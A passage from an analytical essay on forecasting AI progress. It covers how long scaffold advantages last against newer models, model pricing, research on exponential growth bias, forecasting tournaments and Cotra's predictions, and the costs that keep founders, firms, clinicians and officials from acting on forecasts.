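The type of task also matters. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested a Codex-based agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The score rewards finishing levels in few moves. Rodionov ran the agent with GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6-sol, and varied one instruction. One version told the model to keep working until it had finished, and the other told it to stop and report when it was unsure. A script replied to these reports only by telling the model to continue. The second version scored 1.4 to 7.3 points higher, depending on the model and how much it reasoned.

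An agent with a scaffold designed for these games did better still, even with GPT-5.6-sol. The scaffold organised the record of past moves and controlled when to restart a failed level, but contained no extra rules or solutions. The general agent already had instructions for restarting, but when Rodionov had a script do it instead, the agent closed about 34% to 60% of the gap. GPT-5.6-sol had the information it needed but didn't use it reliably. The better scores also took more tokens, so some of the gain may have come from extra computing.

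In the same study, the effect depended strongly on the task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line jobs, the new instruction produced only small gains and losses. Companies train their models heavily on such work, and probably much less on games with hidden rules. This fits the post-training hypothesis, because a model can only have learned to organise its own work in settings similar to those it was trained in.

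Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested how much scaffolds help models of different strengths. They had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, practicing on only 5% of the questions in four tests of reasoning about what other people believe and want. With scaffolds from the same five models, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 49% to 75%, and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash's rose from 76% to 87%.

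The scaffolds raised the score of Gemini, the stronger model, by less than half as many points as GPT-5.4-mini's, but they removed a similar share of errors, 46% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini gained less mostly because it had fewer errors to correct. The pattern was clearer on individual tests. On one test, Gemini started at 49%, no better than GPT-5.4-mini, and gained 42 points. On the two tests where it already scored 82% and 98%, the scaffolds slightly lowered its scores.

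Many of the gains came from replacing the model's reasoning with ordinary code, and from rules that sorted the questions and enforced the answer format. On one test, the strongest scaffolds used simple rules that gave the right answer every time, so their scores are weak evidence about reasoning in general. With a human-designed scaffold for this kind of question, the two models scored almost the same, 93.9% and 94.1%. Good software can therefore make the choice of model almost irrelevant for a narrow, well-understood task, but only some tasks can be reduced to rules like this.

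### How long an advantage lasts

These results allow a rough estimate of how soon newer models catch up with an application. Suppose the application performs G times as well as the bare model it runs on, and bare models improve by a factor of R each year. After t years, the newest bare model is Rᵗ times as good as the old one. It matches the application when Rᵗ = G, which gives

t = log G / log R

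The software's advantage, G, and the models' yearly improvement, R, must be measured in the same terms. If G is a cost saving, R is about 10, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. They therefore equate their hundredfold saving with about two years of progress. If G is a gain in time horizon, R is also about 10 at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, a tenfold advantage lasts 12 months and a hundredfold one lasts 24. An advantage must be about 32-fold (10^1.5) to last eighteen months.

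Few of the measured advantages are that large. Gundlach and colleagues' hundredfold saving and Vats and Golev's fortyfold difference are the extremes of their data, and most of the other studies found little or no difference in success. A twofold advantage would last less than four months.

But the formula compares the newest model with an application that still runs on the old one, and the application's maker can switch to the new model too. If the scaffold still makes the new model G times as good, the application stays G times as good as the bare model however fast models improve. The formula holds only if none of the scaffold's gain carries over to the new model.

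Most scaffolds are probably somewhere in between. If a fraction k of the advantage survives each year, the application is G·kᵗ times as good as the newest bare model, and the two are equal after

t = log G / log(1/k)

When k = 1/R, this is the original formula. The important rate for an application is therefore how quickly new models erode its particular advantage, which can be much slower than the rate at which the models improve.

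| Advantage at the start | No gain carries over, models improve 3.3-fold a year | No gain carries over, models improve 10-fold a year | Half the advantage survives each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| 10-fold | 23 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| 32-fold | 35 months | 18 months | 60 months |
| 100-fold | 47 months | 24 months | 80 months |

The results of Qian and colleagues allow a rough estimate of k. Without a scaffold, Gemini's odds of a correct answer were 3.3 times those of GPT-5.4-mini. The scaffolds multiplied GPT-5.4-mini's odds by 3.1 and Gemini's by 2.1. If none of the benefit had carried over to the stronger model, they would not have helped Gemini at all. Assuming that the odds improve tenfold a year, a threefold advantage that eroded at this pace would last about 18 months, compared with six under the simple formula. The match with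 the eighteen-month rule is a coincidence, because the estimate depends on two models from different companies and four tests of one skill. The scaffolds were also written separately for each model, so the estimate applies to a company that rebuilds its product for every new model.

MLEvolve did better than Malena with Gemma, but that gain didn't carry over to GLM 5.2, where it was far behind. MLEvolve uses the model as a source of text and makes the decisions itself, so a better-trained model can't use what it has learned. Rodionov's restart script also took a decision away from the model, yet it still helped a much stronger model, because that model's own decisions on those games were worse than the script's.

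Neither formula covers copying by other companies, which the size of the advantage does little to prevent.

### When the better model costs more

The simple formula also assumes that customers can afford the newer model. In *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch* (August 2026), Breunig argues that this assumption stopped being safe when Anthropic released Claude Fable. The title borrows the phrase "free lunch" from the programmer Herb Sutter. For decades, programmers had little reason to make their code faster, because a processor with twice the performance would arrive in eighteen months. When that progress slowed in the mid-2000s, they had to think about how to divide up the work.

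Breunig says that spending much time improving a scaffold used to feel silly, because a new model would soon hide most of the scaffold's problems at the same price or lower. Fable was much better than earlier models but also much more expensive. GLM 5.2, which came out in the same week, cost about a ninth as much, and Breunig considers it more than good enough for routine coding, especially with good instructions and background. He often works out a design with Fable and then gives GLM a written brief.

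Software that divides work in this way can save a lot of money. If a fifth of the work goes to Fable and the rest to a model at a ninth of the price, and both models need the same number of tokens for the same work, the total is 0.2 + 0.8/9, or about 29% of the cost of using Fable for everything. The saving depends on sending the right tasks to each model, and a mistake by the cheaper model can cost more than using it saved.

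Some people told Breunig that falling prices would soon make it sensible to use the largest model for everything again. He replies that smaller models will get cheaper too. If both prices fall tenfold, the ratio is still nine to one, but the saving in money is ten times smaller, and at some point a company may decide it isn't worth the trouble. He also notes that Fable's access controls and data-retention rules made some companies and countries think harder about which models they use, which is another reason to spread the work across models.

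An application stays useful for longer when the model that could replace it is expensive. Suppose a new model can do the application's job by itself but costs P times as much. Its price has to fall by a factor of P before customers save money by switching, which adds log P / log R years. If P is 9 and prices fall tenfold a year, this adds about 11 months, so an application with a tenfold advantage in capability would last about 23 months instead of 12. This doesn't apply when G is already a cost saving, because R then includes the fall in price.

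Qian and colleagues provide the strongest experimental support for Breunig's position. Across all their runs, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76% with a scaffold, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without one. Breunig expects better scaffolds to let cheaper models take on more work. But coding is harder to reduce to rules than those tests were, and he gives no usage figures showing how many companies have moved work away from the most expensive models.

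## Why people expect a straight line

Anyone who estimates how long an application will last has to guess how fast models will improve, and people who expect repeated doubling think most such guesses are too low. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this complaint long before Schrittwieser did, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which contrasted an "intuitive linear view" of technology with a "historical exponential view". An exponential trend looks flat at first, so people a thousand years ago were only slightly wrong to expect the future to resemble the past. People today do expect progress, he argues, but they assume it will continue at its present rate.

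In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Kurzweil described arguing with people who thought self-copying nanotechnology was a hundred years away. He agreed that it would take a hundred years at today's rate of progress, but he expected it in 25 because he thought progress would speed up. To fit a century of progress into 25 years, the rate must double about every seven and a half years. Nobody can check that figure, because nobody has a way to measure a year of progress. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a LessWrong post about one of his later books, criticizes him for picking favourable examples and leaving out the many technologies that broke his law. It doesn't name any, but aircraft speed would be one example, since the record stopped rising decades ago.

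His claim about intuition is easier to test than his claim about history, and psychologists had been testing it since the 1970s.

### The experiments on exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor. William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment on it in 1975. According to *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022), participants saw an air-pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148), then guessed what it would be five years later if nobody acted to stop the rise.

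The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it reaches about 22,000 after five more years (the experimenters used 25,000 as the correct answer). Adding the last yearly increase of 93 five more times gives only 613. In some versions of the task, 90% of participants guessed less than half the correct value, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it. Participants did no better when they saw a graph or estimated each of the five years in turn.

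The experiment has flaws. Teichman and Zamir cite a 2022 critique by Hanjo Hamann, who showed that the numbers don't exactly follow an exponential function. Pollution also doesn't have to grow exponentially, so a participant who sensibly expected it to level off would have been counted as biased. Teichman and Zamir reply that many later studies with other designs found the same bias.

In 1977, Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarised the earlier result in a formula. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b each year, people continue the series as if it multiplied by

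α · e^(βb)

Here β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. Someone who extrapolates correctly has a β of 1 and an α of 1. Most people had a β of about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. With an α of 1, a person with those values would estimate the pollution index at about 400 from the numbers and 180 from the graph, when the correct answer is 22,000.

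Timmers and Wagenaar then gave 35 students in Utrecht numbers that shrank by a constant factor, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and asked some of them for the value five years on. The correct answer is 3. The typical β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. By the last number shown, a falling series has already covered most of the distance to the answer, and it can't go below zero. Many growing quantities also have a falling counterpart. For example, a newspaper could report the average time between two crimes instead of the number of crimes. In AI, the price of a given level of performance falls in this way, so people may judge it better than they judge time horizons.

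In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students in Leiden the same growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students underestimated the growth more when they saw more numbers, and those who saw three gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven. The extra numbers didn't make students more sensitive to the growth rate, as β was close to zero in every group. Wagenaar and Timmers think people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more of them. Frequent model releases might mislead people in the same way, because each new model looks like a small step from the last.

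### Savings, loans and interest rates

A low answer in the pollution task could reflect a belief that pollution would stop rising. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011) ruled this out by fixing the growth rate in the question. It asked 99 students in San Diego how much money a saver would have after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years of monthly deposits. About 90% of answers were too low. For deposits of $400 a month at 10% interest, the median answer after 40 years was less than a tenth of the correct amount, about $2.2 million too little.

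Half of the students were given a calculator and told to use it, but they did no better than the others. Their most common method was to add up all the deposits and then add 10% once. Every student in this group still believed the calculator had made their answers more accurate.

People make this mistake to different degrees. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and estimated that about a third of them ignored compounding completely. The more biased people had accumulated fewer assets.

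Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the same link in American household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Interviewers had asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. People first guessed the total they would repay, and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who guesses $1,200 might say 20%, but the true rate is about 35% because the borrower owes less each month. According to McKenzie and Liersch, 98% of respondents gave a rate that was too low.

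Stango and Zinman found that the households with the largest errors borrowed more, saved less and gained more from financial advice, after allowing for many other household characteristics. In an earlier paper, *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (2007), they found that the more biased households also paid 3 to 4 percentage points more interest, but only on loans from finance companies after a 1981 law weakened enforcement of the disclosure rules. Biased households paid no significant extra interest to banks, which regulators supervised closely. This suggests that a clear statement of the interest rate protected them without improving their intuition.

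McKenzie and Liersch doubt that the furniture question measures exponential growth bias. A person could understand compound growth and still get the question wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks. The household data give good evidence that people misjudge loans and that the mistake costs them money, but weaker evidence about why they make it.

### What reduces the error

Teichman and Zamir list several remedies that failed. Prizes for accuracy made people spend longer on their answers without improving them, and raising the reward from $15 to $75 had no effect. Advanced students of economics and business still underestimated growth, though by less than other students.

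People forecast better with immediate feedback. In one study, people made 100 predictions, learned the correct value after each one, and became very accurate. When they had to predict two steps ahead before getting feedback, their errors were about ten times as large, though still small. Israelis, who had lived through very high inflation, also estimated price growth better than Canadians. Few people get such practice with technology forecasts, which often take years to check.

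The coronavirus pandemic let researchers study how people judge exponential growth that matters to them. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in late March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates formed nearly a straight line, and they underestimated growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, which suggests that political messages, as well as arithmetic, influence such estimates.

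In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more, but still not enough. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Participants who forecast in five steps of three days gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one go. In both studies, the people who received help were more likely to support social distancing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports similar success with a short educational message in Germany.

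Working in steps did not help participants in Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 study, probably because they had to work out the growth rate themselves and then repeated the same mistake for each year. Lammers and colleagues gave people the doubling time and made each step exactly one doubling long, so they only had to multiply by two.

The way researchers state the growth rate matters too. *Intuition and exponential growth* gave some participants a daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time.

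| Growth as stated to participants | Share who underestimated | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

Showing people doubling times instead of growth rates greatly reduced the error but did not eliminate it. People did even worse when asked how many cases a slowdown from the fast rate to the slow one would prevent. Of those shown growth rates, 94% underestimated the number, as did 87% of those shown doubling times. This matters for AI because much of the dispute is about whether the time horizon doubles every seven months or every three to four, and people seem especially bad at judging the effect of such a change.

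### Logarithmic charts

The logarithmic axis that METR and others use for time horizons helps people forecast. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each extended 20 epidemic curves. Their forecasts were close to the correct values on logarithmic charts but much too low on ordinary charts, especially for epidemics that were already well advanced.

But logarithmic charts are harder to read. *Is my visualization better than yours* found that people with ordinary charts answered about 90% of simple questions correctly, while people with logarithmic charts often misread the small marks between the labelled values. The logarithmic scale helped when people had to compare curves and predict their growth, which about 40% of those with ordinary charts got wrong. On another question, people guessed too low with ordinary charts and too high with logarithmic ones.

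A logarithmic chart also makes a trend easy to extend with a ruler, even if the trend is about to end. The chart helps people calculate exponential growth correctly, but it doesn't show whether that growth will continue.

### Whether the bias explains views on AI

None of these experiments asked people about AI, so they show only that the bias could lower AI forecasts. Someone who accounted for only a fifth of the growth rate since February 2025, as people did in the 1975 experiment, would have expected a horizon of about 1.9 hours in November 2026, which is almost the same as the straight-line forecast, instead of METR's 27 hours.

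But people can make low forecasts for other reasons, such as a reasoned belief that the trend will end. Real exponentials do level off, so people who expect a slowdown may be applying sensible experience. Ge and colleagues, who fitted sigmoids to METR's data, clearly understood exponential growth. Their forecast was too low because they expected this instance of it to stop.

Other people judge AI by their own use of it, and short everyday questions show little of the improvement. They therefore underestimate past progress, and their forecasts would be too low even if they extrapolated perfectly. They would learn more from trying longer tasks than from learning about compound growth.

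People who remember the broken promises of earlier hype may distrust whatever AI companies predict, whether linear or exponential. This distrust is reasonable when the forecaster benefits from being believed, but it is a poor reason to ignore measurements by outsiders.

A simple experiment could distinguish the bias from doubt about the trend. A researcher would tell people that the time horizon is one hour and doubles every 3.6 months, and ask what it will be in eighteen months if the doubling continues. The correct answer is 32 hours. The researcher would then ask what they actually expect it to be. Someone who answers 6 hours both times has misjudged exponential growth, while someone who answers 32 hours and then 6 understands it but doubts the trend will last. Both misjudgment and doubt can lead to a low forecast, so a low forecast alone isn't evidence that a particular person is biased.

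### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting tournaments record what careful people expected before the outcome was known. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

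When the institute scored the early results, it found similar errors on three widely used AI benchmarks. Across those benchmarks and the olympiad, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%.

These participants had months to think, could use spreadsheets and argued with one another, so a failure to multiply is an unlikely explanation. Superforecasters typically start from how often similar events have happened and adjust cautiously. This habit works well for most political and economic questions but would lead to low forecasts in a field that was changing unusually fast. The tournament is therefore better evidence that able people underestimated AI than that they did so because of exponential growth bias. The four results also aren't independent, because better language models raised all four scores at once.

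In 2025, the institute began regularly surveying a standing panel of AI experts. Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether they learn from their forecasting errors, though many of the questions are about 2030 or later.

### Cotra's forecast and her correction

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest AI time horizon that year was 24 hours. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 made that look too low, and in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

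She had several reasons besides the single estimate. Of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that she counted as longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents given very precise instructions had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would have taken people weeks or months.

Cotra also suspected that very long tasks are not much harder than long ones. A team can usefully split up a month-long software project but not an hour of debugging. If most large projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can do 80-hour tasks might keep working on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. She doubted that this would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

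METR's November measurement was far below this revised guess. The revision seems to have failed mainly because its starting point was too high. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon in February becomes 68 hours by November. The low end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, which would grow to 30 hours at the same rate. Cotra knew the estimate was noisy and wrote that she didn't take it literally, but it still changed her forecast a lot. METR's new tasks may be harder than the old ones, which would make the revised forecast look worse than it was.

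She estimated a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had told her in January that this seemed a little high, but after Claude Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. In November, people at OpenAI were still setting research priorities, so full automation by the end of the year looks unlikely. That doesn't make her estimate a mistake, because she had put the chance of it not happening at 90%.

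### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasts of exponential progress have also been wrong. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. A decade later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. AI became good at finding particular abnormalities in images, but a radiologist also compares scans with the patient's history, talks to other doctors and takes responsibility for the result.

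Driverless cars are a similar case. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first public robotaxi service began in June 2025, in one city with a small number of cars. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver for years, but the technology has spread city by city.

Both forecasts were about systems that do a whole job in the world, where rare errors are dangerous and somebody must accept the liability. The tournament's worst underestimates were about tests with checkable answers. This pattern fits evidence from real work, where the amount of finished software has grown much more slowly than the amount of code. Exponential growth bias can't explain both kinds of error, since it predicts only underestimates. A forecaster could easily expect too little of next year's model and too much of the business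 that uses it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. Hinton and Musk were not extending a measured trend, so their misses are weak evidence against forecasts based on METR's data. People remember these two predictions because they were bold, famous and wrong, much as people who expect rapid progress like to recall the solar forecasts that kept predicting a plateau.

### Scoring misses in both directions

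A fair count would treat a forecast that was too high like one that was equally far too low. For time horizons, the natural unit of error is the doubling, calculated as

error = log₂ (forecast / outcome)

A positive error means the forecast was too high. Multiplying the error by the doubling time converts it to months. The table compares several forecasts with METR's 27 hours and uses 3.6 months as the doubling time.

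| Forecast for late 2026 | Hours | Error in doublings | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from early 2025 | 1.8 | −3.9 | 14 too low |
| Doubling every 7 months from early 2025 | 8 | −1.8 | 6 too low |
| Doubling every 4 months from early 2025 | 37 | +0.5 | 2 too high |
| Cotra's median in January 2026 | 24 | −0.2 | Under 1 too low |
| Cotra's revised guess | Over 100 | At least +1.9 | At least 7 too high |

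Kwa's rough error for a single model is a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling, so measurement error alone could explain the two smallest misses. Measured in hours, the straight line missed by 25 and Cotra's revised guess by at least 73, about three times as much. Measured in doublings, the straight line was twice as far off as the revised guess. Anyone who scores forecasts has to choose the unit before seeing the results, or the choice will favour one side.

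The first three rows are also calculations made after the event, and only Cotra's were real forecasts. To learn which kind of miss is more common, someone would have to collect forecasts as people make them, including those later forgotten. Each would need a date and an outcome that others could check. "Better than a radiologist" doesn't qualify until the forecaster specifies which tasks count.

Probabilities need a different measure, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84. Someone who had been 97.7% sure of a million robotaxis in 2020 would also score about 0.95, because the measure penalises excessive doubt and excessive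 confidence equally.

The choice of questions can still bias the result. The errors will mostly be underestimates in a tournament about benchmarks that AI companies are trying to beat, and overestimates in one about driverless taxis and hospital staffing. Scoring forecasts of capability and adoption separately would show whether the same people make both errors.

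## Why acting on the forecast is costly

Someone can forecast AI progress accurately and still not act on the forecast. Planning for much better models means accepting a loss or a risk now, such as dropping a product or raising an alarm that may prove false, for a benefit that comes later and often goes to other people.

### Founders with a product to lose

In *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival* (2026), Steve Blank, who teaches entrepreneurship at Stanford, describes a founder he calls Chris. Chris had spent five years on software for autonomous vehicles. The war in Ukraine had produced dozens of companies working on the same problem, some with larger and better-funded teams. Blank lists the reasons founders give for not changing course: they can't throw away years of work, their investors funded this specific idea, and their staff believe in the plan.

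Most of these reasons concern other people's expectations, so a founder who privately accepts the forecast still has to disappoint investors, staff and customers to act on it. Chris isn't a clear example, because he hadn't noticed what was happening. Joel Liu of Vidline is a closer one, since he suspected months ahead that OpenAI would copy his feature. We can only guess why founders in his position carry on, but doing so can be reasonable. A product that still earns money is worth running until it stops earning, and a founder who closes early can't benefit if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

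Other founders acted only once the models had caught up. Ryze AI, Ira Bodnar's advertising management start-up, saw its success rate in sales pitches fall from 70% to 20% after Anthropic connected Claude to Meta's advertising system, Bodnar said in Rahul M's *'Claude AI Killed My Startup'* (2026). Ryze switched within weeks to software for agencies. Reforged Labs, which made video advertisements for games, had raised $3.9 million and had Supercell and King as clients. It closed after three years because studios could build the same tools themselves with newer models, according to Outlook Respawn. Its chief executive preferred to close rather than let the company decline slowly.

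### Firms with yearly budgets

At METR's latest rate, the time horizon grows tenfold between annual budgets. Ethan Mollick writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that companies that made their AI plans before the winter of 2025 planned for models that could handle about two hours of work and made mistakes fairly often. Within months, one prompt could yield at least sixteen hours of work.

Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in the first few months of the year. It had urged staff to use AI tools, especially Claude Code, and ranked engineers by how much they used them. Its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said he was "back to the drawing board" (Bratton, 2026, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). By August, four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools and the cost per token had fallen, according to Rogelberg's *After blowing through its entire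 2026 AI budget in months* (2026). Uber had reused stored prompts, changed its default model settings and shown engineers what they were spending.

Naga didn't say whether total use had risen, and a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. Rogelberg cites the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. That is 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, or 2.75 times the spending.

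Uber misjudged how much its own staff would use AI, partly because it rewarded them for using more. The case shows how a yearly budget can fail, but the idea that managers keep outdated plans to avoid admitting a mistake is conjecture. Managers may also doubt the benefit of AI. In May, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect AI use with more useful features for customers.

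### Professionals with a reputation to protect

*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at Johns Hopkins in which 276 clinicians judged a fictional doctor treating a patient with diabetes. On a seven-point scale of clinical skill, the doctor scored 5.93 without AI, 4.99 when using AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when relying on it to make the decision. Yet the same clinicians thought AI was useful for accurate assessments (4.30 on average) and rated a version customised for their institution higher (4.96).

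The participants were volunteers from one health system, so the size of the penalty may differ elsewhere. Patients seem to penalize AI use too. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports that 1,030 people gave doctors who advertised their use of AI lower ratings for warmth and competence, and were less willing to book appointments with them. A doctor could therefore expect AI to improve medicine quickly and still have good reason not to be the first to rely on it.

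Among programmers, the threat is more to their sense of what their job is. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners said their work was moving further from the work that had defined them. One asked whether he could stand behind something AI had made.

None of these studies measured forecasts, so the claim that worry about status makes professionals expect slower progress is conjecture. Surveys of workers seem to support it at first. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that in December 2025, 10% of workers feared losing their own job to AI, but 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry. Ipsos' *What workers are saying about AI* found that only 6% expected AI to replace their own job.

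But people who give these answers may not be deceiving themselves. If AI eliminated one job in ten in every industry, everyone would be right to expect layoffs, and nine in ten would be right to feel safe. Highly educated workers also changed their minds quickly. In the Boston Fed's 2024 survey, no one with a doctorate feared losing their job to AI, but a year later 14% did.

### Officials and false alarms

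Suppose an official pays a personal cost F for a false alarm and M for acting too late. If the danger is real with probability p, sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)·F and waiting has an expected cost of p·M. The official does better by acting when

p > F / (F + M)

If lateness would hurt the public nine times as much as a false alarm, the public is better off with a warning whenever the danger is more than 10% likely. An official who suffers four times as much from a false alarm as from lateness will wait until it is 80% likely. The two can agree that the probability is 50% and still want different things. (These ratios are only illustrations.)

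The World Health Organization's response to Ebola in 2014 is the best-known example. The WHO declared an emergency in August, after nearly 1,000 people had died, though the scale of the epidemic had become clear in May or June. An independent panel found that criticism of the WHO as alarmist over H1N1 influenza contributed to the delay, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal.

The internal emails and memos that the Associated Press obtained give other reasons for the delay, which CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* describes as worries about angering the African governments, hurting their economies and interfering with the pilgrimage to Mecca. The WHO called the accusation of political motives categorically untrue, according to KFF's *WHO Denies Accusations It Delayed Declaring Ebola A Public Health Emergency*. The WHO's senior Ebola official,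 Bruce Aylward, also argued that the declaration mostly led countries to restrict travel, which would mean that an alarm could do harm even when it was correct.

Voters can create the same incentive. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports more recent research suggesting that legislators underestimate voters' support for preparation. If so, some officials are avoiding preparation because they overestimate the political penalty for it.

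Applying this to AI policy is conjecture. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed pacing AI development in the US and China. President Trump rejected the idea, citing the risk of losing the American lead to China, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, so fear of a false alarm wasn't the only obstacle.

### Who gains from exponential forecasts

The people who predict rapid progress have interests too. GZERO Media points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for stock market listings while spending heavily on data centres, so they and their investors gained from excitement about future models. It adds that calls to slow down suited them because they were having trouble financing and building the data centres. The Irish Times' *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) gives another motive. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, which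 rich companies can afford more easily than their challengers.

Campaigners who warn about AI can gain attention and money. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, who guesses that they may have raised close to a billion dollars. The article's author was already hostile to the campaigners.

Self-interest doesn't explain all of these warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence. *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (The Korea Times, 2026) noted that Anthropic stated in a regulatory filing that its products might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing is limited evidence of sincerity, because companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding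 up its research in August was lower than its private one, which is hard to explain as hype.

Critics of the forecasts also have careers and audiences, so you can't tell who is right from motives alone. These motives are a reason to prefer measurements by outsiders and forecasts that people can score later.

### Building now or waiting

A person who accepts the forecast and is free to act on it still has to choose when to start. Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when someone with a long calculation should put off buying a computer, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They wrote the paper as a joke, but its algebra is sound.

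Let N be the number of months the job would take on today's machine, T the doubling time of computing speed and s the number of months spent waiting. The later machine is 2^(s/T) times as fast, so the job ends after

F(s) = s + N · 2^(−s/T)

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month and shortens the calculation by a smaller and smaller amount. The best moment to start is when the two effects balance:

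1 = N · (ln 2 / T) · 2^(−s/T)

Solving for s gives

s* = t_c · ln(N / t_c), where t_c = T / ln 2

If N is smaller than t_c, the logarithm is negative and it is best to start at once. If N is larger, it is best to wait until the job would take t_c. When speed doubles every 18 months, t_c is 26 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, t_c would be 5.2 months.

| Length of the job at today's speed | Speed doubles every 18 months | Speed doubles every 3.6 months |
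|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Start now, finish in 6 | Wait 0.7, finish in 5.9 |
| 12 months | Start now, finish in 12 | Wait 4.4, finish in 9.5 |
| 24 months | Start now, finish in 24 | Wait 7.9, finish in 13.1 |
| 60 months | Wait 21.7, finish in 47.7 | Wait 12.7, finish in 17.9 |

Waiting saves very little time unless the job is much longer than t_c, and it can lose time if progress stops. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the argument, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. For the 12-month job in the last column, waiting 4.4 months saves about 2.5 months if progress continues and wastes 4.4 months if progress stops on the first day. So waiting saves time on average only if the trend has at least a 64% chance of holding, though someone who saw progress stop could cut the wait short.

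The five-month threshold is also misleading for AI, because METR's 3.6 months is the doubling time of the time horizon, and a model whose horizon doubles doesn't necessarily work twice as fast. One Useful Thing reports a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the model was 6 to 49 times as fast as the engineers, which can't be calculated from its time horizon.

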